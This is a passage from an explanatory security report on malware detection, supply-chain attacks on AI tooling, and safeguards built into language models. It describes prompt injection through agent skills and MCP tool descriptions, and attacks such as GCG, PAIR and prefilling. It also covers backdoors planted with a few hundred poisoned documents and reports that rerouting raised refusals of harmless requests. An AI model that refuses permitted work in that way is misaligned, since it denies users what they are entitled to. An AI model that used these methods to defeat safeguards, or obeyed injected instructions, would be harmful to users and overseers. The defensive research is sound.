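| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| 75 new families | 0.9% | not reported | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

The paper's text gives the ROC AUC in the top row as 0.9949, which does not affect the comparison.

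On the challenge set, the detector looks good by ROC AUC but poor by PR AUC. This can happen when malware is rare. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 harmless files and 10 malicious ones, and 40 of the harmless files score higher than all the malicious ones while the other 960 score lower. Each malicious file outscores 96% of the harmless files, so the ROC AUC is 0.96. But an analyst who checks the files from the highest score down will go through 40 false alarms before reaching any malware, and the PR AUC is only 0.12. With 1,000 malicious files in the same position, the ROC AUC would still be 0.96, but the PR AUC would rise to 0.87.

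Unlike the ROC AUC, the PR AUC depends on how common malware is, for the same reason that most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. In the challenge test, a malicious file scored lower than about 13,900 harmless files on average. That is under 5% of the harmless files, but more than twice the number of malicious files in the set. The PR AUC is closer to what a security team would experience, but even this test makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, because far fewer than 2% of the files in most companies' mail are malicious.

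ROC AUC and PR AUC can rank detectors in opposite orders. On Android apps from the challenge set, a detector trained only on Android apps had a ROC AUC of 0.9101 and a PR AUC of 0.2374. A detector trained on all six file formats in the data set had a lower ROC AUC (0.8700) but a higher PR AUC (0.7644).

Joyce and colleagues conclude that detection clearly degrades for new families. The PR AUC of 0.8992 is not enough to show this, because malware made up half of the files in the full test but less than 1% in the new-family test. The PR AUC would have fallen somewhat even if the new families were no harder to detect. The paper does not include a fairer comparison, which would mix 2,709 files from known families with the same harmless files.

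The evidence on evasive files is stronger. The PR AUC was much lower in the challenge test than in the new-family test, even though the challenge test had a higher share of malicious files, which should have raised it. The ROC AUC also fell, meaning that the chance of a harmless file outscoring a malicious one rose from at most 0.5% to 4.6%. The evasive files came from all 64 weeks, including the training period, so they were not necessarily new. A file can therefore be hard to detect even when the detector has trained on other malware from the same month.

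The high overall score can hide such weaknesses. Twelve families account for 34% of the malware in the training and test sets, so a detector can score well by recognising common families. The test data also ended only 12 weeks after the training data, so the test doesn't show how a detector would perform after a year without retraining.

### Can one detector handle both drift and evasion?

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, started with AdvDA, a detector that adapts to drift. AdvDA turns each program into an image, and a neural network classifies the image. The network trains on many labelled old files and a few labelled new ones. Meanwhile, a second network tries to tell old files from new ones using the first network's internal features. The training minimises

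$$L_{\text{old}}+0.5\,L_{\text{new}}+0.02\,\Omega$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ measure the classification errors on old and new files, and $\Omega$ measures how well the second network can tell the two periods apart. Minimising $\Omega$ pushes the detector to rely on features that old and new files share.

The old malware dated from March to May 2024. For each month from July to November, Li and colleagues trained the detector on the old files plus 500 labelled files from that month, then tested it on the next month's malware. In each test month, between 35% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

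The detector was tested against two attacks. In the pixel attack, the attacker has full access to the detector and changes each pixel of the image by up to 2 or 8 levels out of 255. The altered image does not have to match any working program. In the program attack, MalGuise, the attacker sees only the detector's score and modifies the program itself without changing what it does. The defences were forms of adversarial training. The table shows results averaged over the five test months and three false alarm rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%).

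| What the detector trained on | Success of pixel attack, 8 levels | Success of program attack | Unaltered malware detected | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked files | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Pixel changes up to 2 levels | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Pixel changes up to 8 levels | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Modified programs, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
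| Modified programs, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Protection against one attack did not carry over to the other. Training on modified programs left the detector completely vulnerable to the pixel attack. Training on pixel changes made little difference to the program attack, whose success rate varied more from month to month than between these versions of the detector. Protection also did not extend to larger changes of the same type. The detector trained on pixel changes of up to 2 levels held the success rate of the 2-level pixel attack to 3.2%, but the 8-level attack usually succeeded.

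The program attack succeeds least often against the detector in the bottom row, but that detector is the worst in the table. It misses 69% of unaltered malware, so most attackers would not need to evade it. The attack success rates exclude these misses because Li and colleagues attacked only files that all nine versions of the detector had caught, between 54 and 541 files per test. If the measured rates applied to every file a detector catches, the undefended detector would still catch about 61% of all malware under the program attack. The version trained on modified new files would catch 66%, and the version trained on modified old and new files would catch 30%.

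The program attack is the more realistic threat, since an attacker has to send a working program. It succeeded only 12.9% of the time against the undefended detector, which is surprising because the same attack succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network is not very sensitive to small local changes. However, the attack was not designed for such a network, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

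For future work, they propose running two detectors side by side, each trained on a different attack, and blocking any file that either one flags. An attacker would then have to fool both detectors with the same program. But if each detector flags 1% of harmless files, the pair could flag up to 2%.

### What the remedies cost

*Retraining* is the usual response to drift, and getting labels is harder than getting the computing power. Li and colleagues needed only 15 minutes on one graphics card to update the undefended detector each month, but they also needed 500 labelled files. With fewer, the detector became unusable at low false alarm rates. Experts can label a file by taking the program apart or by running it and studying what it does, but hundreds of thousands of new malicious files appear every day. Joyce and colleagues instead waited for antivirus products to agree, which takes less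 work, but a developer who waits 30 days for each label is always at least a month behind.

A developer can save some effort by retraining only when the files have changed. To check this without labels, the developer can train a classifier to tell last month's files from this month's. If it does no better than guessing, the two months look alike. Kalný and colleagues cite an experiment by Mishra and Stamp that measured change in a different way. Retraining only after a change produced about 40% fewer models than retraining on a schedule, with accuracy within 0.5%. But files can change without becoming harder to detect. When Kalný and colleagues compared several measures of drift on six malware families, none was best for every pair of families.

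A detector can also *decline to decide* on unfamiliar files. Transcend, a framework from 2017, compares a new file with known examples of each class. If the detector calls the file harmless, Transcend calculates

$$p=\frac{\text{known harmless files at least as unusual as the new file}}{\text{all known harmless files}}$$

If only 5 of 1,000 known harmless files are as unusual as the invoice viewer, $p$ is 0.005, and the scanner can send the file to an analyst instead of delivering it. Jurečková and Jureček explain that the user sets the cut-off based on the accuracy they want and the share of files that analysts are willing to inspect. At a company that scans a million files, setting aside even 1% would leave analysts with 10,000 files to examine and recipients waiting for those files. Setting files aside also works better against drift than against evasion, because a skilled attacker can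 try to make a file look ordinary as well as harmless.

The third remedy is to *watch behaviour at run time*, usually by running the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage. Attackers can disguise a program's code, but a program that steals passwords still has to read them at some point. Li and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as too slow to scale. If each file took two minutes, a million files would take about 33,000 hours of machine time. Some malware also checks whether it is in a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it is. Watching programs run on employees' computers avoids this problem, but some damage may already be done by the time the monitor raises an alarm.

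These remedies work better together. Jurečková and Jureček describe a system by Augello and colleagues in which a device checks files with a lightweight detector and sends only the doubtful ones to a slower detector in the cloud. Most files are then classified quickly, but a malicious file that the lightweight detector classifies as harmless with high confidence never reaches the slower one.

### Malware that calls a language model

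In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware Google had found that calls a language model while it runs. The February 2026 edition added HONESTCUE, and the May 2026 edition analysed PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET had discovered. Cisco Talos researchers found CLOSEDQUORUM, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026).

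| Malware | What it gets from a model | Maturity when reported |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to collect documents and system details | Used against Ukraine by APT28, a Russian state group |
| QUIETVAULT | Help finding more passwords and keys, from AI tools already on the victim's machine | Used in real attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code | Experimental, with a self-update function switched off |
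| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts to steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and start another program | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes to operate an Android phone | Working backdoor, but not found in any app on Google Play |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A choice of next action, by vote among four models | Analysed only in a copy without working keys |

Most of these programs were experiments or had no confirmed victims. According to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* (2025), researchers at New York University created PROMPTLOCK, which ESET at first mistook for a real threat. As of February 2026, Google had not seen any state-backed group gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Three months later, its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, still called such malware "mostly experimental"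 in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest exception, since Google observed it in live operations as early as June 2025.

By November 2026, Google was paying more attention to agents that attackers run on their own servers. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes one that compares web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack without human help. A scanner on the victim's computer would find no language-model requests, because the model runs on the attacker's side. Google says these tools currently favor speed over stealth and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

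Malware that calls a model weakens signatures most directly. If PROMPTFLUX worked as intended, it would rewrite itself every hour, and a signature for one version might not match the next. Learned detectors that read files without running them also lose information. HONESTCUE's file contains a request for code rather than the code, and the malware compiles the code it receives in memory without saving it to disk, so a detector like the EMBER2024 baseline could examine only the file that makes the request. The safeguards of the model that the malware calls may not help either, because a request for a short program that downloads a file can look harmless out of context.

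Network defences are also less effective against CLOSEDQUORUM. Defenders often block the servers from which attackers send commands, but CLOSEDQUORUM gets its decisions from commercial AI services that many companies use every day. Attackers can also imitate this traffic without using a model. In *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)*, the network security company Akamai reports finding malware that disguised its messages to the attacker's server as requests to a language model. The messages lacked fields that such requests normally contain, but a defender would have to inspect the contents of the traffic to notice.

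Malware that depends on a model also gives defenders new things to look for. It usually has to contain instructions for the model, the address of an AI service and a key to use it. Cisco Talos built a tool that searches file records for these traces. The provider can also cancel the key, which may disable every copy of the malware that uses it. This fix is temporary if attackers can get another key. PROMPTSPY can receive new keys while it runs, and Help Net Security reports a growing trade in stolen access to AI models.

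Watching behaviour holds up better than the other methods, because the malware still has to act on the victim's machine. PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from a model, but it still copies documents into a folder and sends them to the attacker's server. A company can also limit which of its programs may contact AI services. If only the office agent may do so, a request from an invoice viewer is suspicious whatever it contains. That rule would not catch malware that sends its requests through the office agent or, like QUIETVAULT, uses AI tools the company has approved.

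## Malicious files, tools and training data in the AI supply chain

The office agent depends on things other people made: a model file, software packages, add-ons for new tasks, connections to outside tools and the text in its model's training data. An attacker can tamper with any of these, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

### Model files

A model file mainly holds the model's parameters, which can be billions of numbers, but some formats can also hold instructions. Pickle, a format built into the programming language Python, stores a list of steps for rebuilding objects in memory. A step can call almost any function on the computer, so loading a hostile pickle file can run the attacker's code before the model produces any output. Researchers have found such files on public model-sharing sites.

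The most reliable defence is a file format that has no way to specify code to run. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and runs nothing from the file.

If a model is available only as a pickle file, the company can scan it for suspicious function calls. A scanner that checks for a list of dangerous functions will miss any not on the list, so it is safer to allow only the few functions a model needs. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has done this by default since version 2.6. An older version of the same restriction had a flaw that let hostile files run code, so it makes sense to open an untrusted file first on an isolated machine with no passwords or network connection, and to save the model's weights there in a safer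 format.

A numbers-only format protects only the loading step. Some models work only if the user runs the Python code that comes with them, and that code can do anything a malicious pickle file can. Whoever trained the model may also have given it hidden harmful behaviour, which is stored in the numbers themselves, so a scanner that looks for code will not find it.

### The TeamPCP compromises

In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, helped numerous victims of attacks that came through ordinary software packages. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes a cycle in which the group hides malware in a programming tool to steal credentials from the programmers who install it. Some of those programmers maintain other tools, so the group can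 use their credentials to publish malicious versions of those tools too.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) traces the backdoored LiteLLM package of March 2026 back to a breach at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. After the breach, which it disclosed on 1 March, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. Aqua says the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones. TeamPCP compromised Trivy on 19 March, tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March and LiteLLM on 24 March. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their release process and believe the attack reached them that way, according to a summary in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU.

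LiteLLM was a valuable target because it often has access to keys for several model providers. In one of the two malicious versions, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff, writing for LiteLLM in *Security Townhall Updates*, say about 40 minutes. NHS Digital reports in an alert that the packages were uploaded at 10:39 and quarantined at 13:38, which agrees with the three hours given in other reports.

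Google says TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant found that the group also stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain* (Otto, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 organisations were compromised. Australian police charged two men in August 2026, but the charges do not prove that the men carried out the attacks.

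### What a valid signature proves

Software publishers often sign their packages so that users can detect tampering. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The user's software computes the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key. If the check passes, someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this file, but that person may have stolen the key, and the file may still be malicious.

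A *provenance record* is a signed statement of how a package was built, including which source code and build service produced it. These records are effective against impostor packages, because an attacker who uploads a package under a confusingly similar name cannot normally produce a record that names the real project's source code.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages with valid provenance records under the name of TanStack, a popular set of web programming tools. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for such records, the attackers got their own code to run inside TanStack's release process. They took the token the process used to prove its identity and published the packages with it. The records correctly named TanStack's source code, build service and release process, so a check of any of these would have passed. The attack went on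 to affect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The worm that spread it was called Mini Shai-Hulud, and Krebs attributes the Shai-Hulud worm to TeamPCP.

The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the packages had records at Build Level 3, the strictest level of the SLSA standard. The SLSA project disputes this because Level 3 requires that one build cannot plant files for another and cannot reach the signing keys, and TanStack's build service guaranteed neither. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is specific, since the attack depended on both weaknesses. Even Level 3 would not help if a developer approved malicious source code, because the build service would still turn it into a malicious package.

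As a stronger check, an independent party can rebuild the package from the public source code and compare it with the published version. This could have exposed the LiteLLM attack. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs found the malicious code in the published packages but not in the public source. The comparison works only if the same source always produces the same package, and it cannot detect malicious code in the source itself.

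Publishers can also monitor their own releases. Both TanStack release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and according to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

### Fixed versions

A company can configure its software to install only exact versions of components that the company has already checked, ideally identified by their hashes. A malicious update then has no effect until someone chooses to install it. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the program and everything it needs, because its developers had specified exact versions of its components.

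Staying on a fixed version does not help if that version is already malicious, and it delays security updates along with malicious ones. A company can reduce the first risk by refusing any version less than a week old. This would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, whether they were available for 40 minutes or three hours. But it works only if somebody discovers the problem during that week. In March, the researcher Callum McMahon reported the malware after it severely disrupted his own computer.

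After the March attack, LiteLLM released a clean version through a new release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). Attackers compromised the release process again on 21 October. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.107.0 carried malware that stole credentials. The attackers published it on PyPI and also as a Docker image, a route that had been safe in March. Earlier versions were unaffected, so users who had pinned one were again protected.

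Arghire (2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*) writes that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to both submit and approve the malicious packages. An approval step adds little protection if one attacker can control both the submitting and approving accounts. The similarity to the March attack does not show that TeamPCP was responsible, because someone published the source code of a version of its worm in May, so others could have used it.

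Mandiant recommends that companies keep an automatically updated inventory of their software components, so that once an attack is public they can check whether they have installed the affected version. The inventory can shorten the time in which stolen credentials still work, though it cannot prevent the attack. Separating systems can also limit the damage. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the attackers reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. This is the company's own account, though it also hired Mandiant for an independent audit.

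### Agent skills

A *skill* is an add-on for an AI agent. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, each skill is a text file with instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent reads the instructions when it needs them and follows them with whatever access it has to the user's computer. Most users get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that hundreds of the more than 3,016 skills analysed looked malicious. Some only had careless flaws, such as excessive permissions, but others were deliberate attacks. One publisher released 314 malicious skills disguised as tools for tasks such as tracking finances or analysing social media.

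One of them, called "Yahoo Finance", shows why ordinary scanning failed. No antivirus product flagged it, because the archive contained almost no code. Its setup instructions told users to download and run a program that was malware. Several antivirus products recognised that program, but it was not in the archive they had scanned.

Other companies also found many malicious skills. Koi Security counted 341 among the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, or 12%, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* reports that around 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February were malicious. These figures reflect attacks on a real marketplace, but they don't measure how many people fell victim. They also depend heavily on a few prolific attackers. Koi linked 335 of its 341 malicious skills to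 one campaign, and without that campaign the share would have been about 0.2%.

VirusTotal has a language model read the whole skill, including its instructions, and summarise what it would do. ClawHub now checks every new skill with this service, and can then approve the skill, add a warning or block it. This addresses the weakness that the Yahoo Finance skill exploited, but attackers have ways around it. OpenSourceMalware found skills that kept the harmful content on outside websites, which an attacker can change after the scan. The scanning model is also open to prompt injection, because it has to read text that an attacker wrote. Mandiant reports that TeamPCP tried prompt injection against scanners that use language models.

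Removing a malicious skill from the marketplace may not remove every copy. OpenSourceMalware found that skills ClawHub had deleted were still in the marketplace's public code repository, which many people copy. A skill's effects can also last after it is deleted. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change how the agent behaves in later sessions, so a user who deletes one may also have to clean the agent's memory.

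Another option is to scan inside the agent as it works. A June post by VirusTotal (2026) describes a scanner that by default lets the agent continue if the scanner cannot reach VirusTotal. An optional setting blocks only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged as malicious, so an attacker can get past it by changing one byte.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Many agents connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server sends the agent each tool's name, description and list of required inputs. The agent's model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so a prompt injection in a description can reach the model even if the agent never uses that tool.

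Suppose an employee connects the office agent to a currency converter and approves the tool based on its description. A week later, the tool's server sends a new description containing an instruction for the model to include the customer's account details with every request. If the agent's software asks for approval only once, the employee will never see the new description.

The software can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved description and input list, and comparing it with a hash of what the server sends at each connection. If the hashes differ, the software disables the tool until someone approves the new version. The check takes almost no computing time, but employees who must approve many harmless changes may stop reading them. It also doesn't catch a description that was malicious from the start.

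More seriously, the server can change what the tool does without changing its description. The currency converter could start keeping a copy of every invoice it receives, or return results that contain hidden instructions. A company can prevent silent changes to the server's code by running one set version on its own machine, provided it starts with a genuine copy. According to SiliconANGLE, Google found that TeamPCP had published copies of MCP servers with malware added. A hash of the description would not have exposed these, since malware can be added to the code without changing the description.

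### How few documents can poison a model

Attackers can plant text in a model's training data, which is known as *data poisoning*. One aim is to create a *backdoor*, here meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a laboratory study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

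The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, generally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set, each containing some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

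The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues used *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens, where $q_i$ is the probability that a model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i\Big)$$

The researchers compared the models' output with and without the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

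For the largest model, the 250 planted documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

The success of two other backdoors also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In one experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied when the trigger was present. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

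These results show that a small number of documents can be enough to poison a model, but not that anyone has done this to a commercial one. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They chose to make the models produce gibberish because it is easy to measure, but this is a fairly harmless behaviour. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models.

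Checking a random sample of the data is unlikely to find so few documents. If the largest data set contained 260 million documents, a team that read 260,000 of them would have only a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250. Automatic filters are more promising. False alarms matter less here than in a company's email, because a developer can usually do without some harmless text. A filter that caught 80% of the 250 documents would leave 50, fewer than the 100 that failed in the study. But an attacker could plant 1,250 documents to get 250 through, and text that reads normally would be harder to filter than gibberish.

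Hashes and signatures can show that nobody has changed a data set since its publisher released it, but not that the web pages in it were harmless when the publisher collected them.

A company that downloads a finished model can't filter its training data. It can test how the model behaves, but ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Even a close guess may reveal nothing. In the language-switching experiment, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor.

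## Safeguards trained into or read from the model's internal activity

People with access to a model's parameters can examine what happens between input and output, while those who test it only from outside have to guess which inputs will make it misbehave. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Software can monitor these numbers for signs of trouble, and training can change them.

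An attacker can word a request for a phishing email in many ways, but the model still has to write a phishing email for the attack to work. If the different wordings lead to similar activations, a safeguard that targets those activations might stop jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

There is some evidence that a jailbreak may work by disabling refusal while the model still shows internal signs that the request is harmful. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that had been through training meant to erase its harmful knowledge. In the middle layers, successful jailbreaks used largely different parameters from plain harmful requests, which helped them get around the erasure. Towards the final layers, the two followed increasingly similar paths. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information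 between tokens. Jailbreaks suppressed some heads, while others still responded to the harmful content. Interfering with eight of the suppressed heads raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 0% to over 95%.

### Representation rerouting

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation rerouting, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful content no longer lead to harmful output. The training uses a harmful set of requests and responses, written by a model without safety training, and a harmless set of ordinary conversations and XSTest, prompts that test whether a model refuses too much. For Llama-3, the researchers added examples of correct refusals to the harmless set. They also removed the requests from some harmful examples, because Llama-3 normally refuses such requests and the training has to act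 on the activations that occur once refusal has failed.

The software keeps an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $h_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$, the two losses are

$$L_s=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),h_\theta(x_s))\big),\qquad L_r=\lVert h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2$$

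The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations were (3, 4), moving them to (4, −3) would bring $L_s$ to zero, and training would not move them further. $L_r$ penalises any change to the activations on harmless text, so a shift from (3, 4) to (3, 5) would give a penalty of 1.

At step $t$ of $T$, the training minimises

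$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

For Llama-3, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150. The harmful loss starts with a weight of 10 and the harmless loss with a weight of 0. The weights are 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and both are 5 at the end. Training therefore begins by disrupting harmful processing, then puts more and more weight on keeping other processing unchanged. The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one graphics chip.

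A user who openly asks the finished model for a phishing email should get an ordinary refusal. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the response may break down into incoherent text. Zou and colleagues suggest that software could detect the disruption and show the user a proper message instead.

The tests used requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks, and attacks that played no part in the method's training. Of the attacks in the table, GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request, PAIR and TAP-T use another language model to write the attack, and prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. The adversarially trained version of Mistral, another open model, was trained against GCG.

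| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

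Adversarial training gave slightly better protection against GCG but far less against attacks it had not been trained on. In 2024 this looked like strong evidence that a safeguard inside the model could generalise.

The protection extended less well to new kinds of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harmful content at a time, protection against another category depended largely on how similar the two were. Training on cybercrime, for example, protected less well against other kinds of harm than training on broader categories did. The method can only disrupt content that someone included in the harmful set.

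General ability hardly suffered. Mistral's score on a conversation test fell from 7.60 to 7.53, compared with 6.00 after adversarial training. But both models refused more harmless requests. Llama-3's refusal rate on a sample of 500 rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%.

### What later tests found

Later attacks succeeded far more often. The 2025 re-test in *The Attacker Moves Second* broke rerouting every time. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% success on both released models. They made three changes to an attack that Zou and colleagues had already tried, which alters the numbers that represent the input rather than its words. In the original test, that attack had succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3.

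Rerouting's harmful training set consists of harmful text rather than a list of jailbreaks, so the method does not quite fit among defences that train on known attacks, where *The Attacker Moves Second* places it. Rerouting more likely fails because its training moves only the activations that its examples produce, and a determined attacker can find other activations that lead to the same output.

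The benefit of rerouting can be small even when the attacker does not adapt to it. Wang and colleagues tested it on a mixture of jailbreaks from six methods. It reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 11.2% on Llama-2, but only from 16.4% to 14.8% on Llama-3. They were promoting a competing method, which reduced it only to 12.2% on Llama-3. Their unprotected Llama-3 resisted GCG much better than Zou and colleagues' did, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

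Rerouting also does little against many prompt injections. Zou and colleagues say the method targets content that a model should never produce. But if an injected instruction tells the office agent to forward last month's invoices, the agent writes an ordinary email to the wrong person, and its activations may be much like those for a legitimate email. In their tests on agents, rerouting cut compliance by over 80%, even when the software forced the model to start a tool call, but the requests were for plainly harmful actions, such as sending a message about a fake lottery win.

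### Latent adversarial training

Unlike the rerouting losses, *latent adversarial training* searches for activations that an attacker might find. It works like the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that the simulated attacker changes the activations instead of the input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it against classes of attack that they had kept out of training. They reasoned that activations represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than the input does, so one change to the activations might stand in for many different inputs.

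In a later version, the simulated attacker aims for a particular harmful response. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the objective compactly as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2<6}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model that turns a request $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ is the part that turns those activations into output. The desired response is $y$, the harmful response is $\tilde y$, and $L$ is a loss like the one used for image classifiers.

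Suppose $x$ asks for a phishing email, $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde y$ is the email. The software searches in 16 small steps for a change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the email more likely and the refusal less likely. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model refuses despite $\delta$, and repeats the search as the model changes.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the activations at four layers of Llama-3 while training it to refuse harmful requests. Prefilling attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after latent adversarial training. PAIR attacks succeeded 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3% of the time, respectively, so ordinary refusal training made them more successful. Latent adversarial training took nine times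 as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while adversarial training with GCG attacks on Llama-2 took more than 6,500 times as much.

The Llama-3 version was also trained against changes to the numbers that represent the input, so these gains do not come from latent adversarial training alone. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" their grading software counted were false. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers also managed to break the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

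The same method can weaken a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, because the simulated attacker searches directly for activations that cause the bad behaviour. This could help a company that has downloaded a model it does not fully trust. The company would need to be able to train the model and have at least a vague idea of what the backdoor makes it do.

As with images, the training guarantees nothing against changes larger than the limit on $\delta$, or against smaller ones that the search missed.

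### Linear probes

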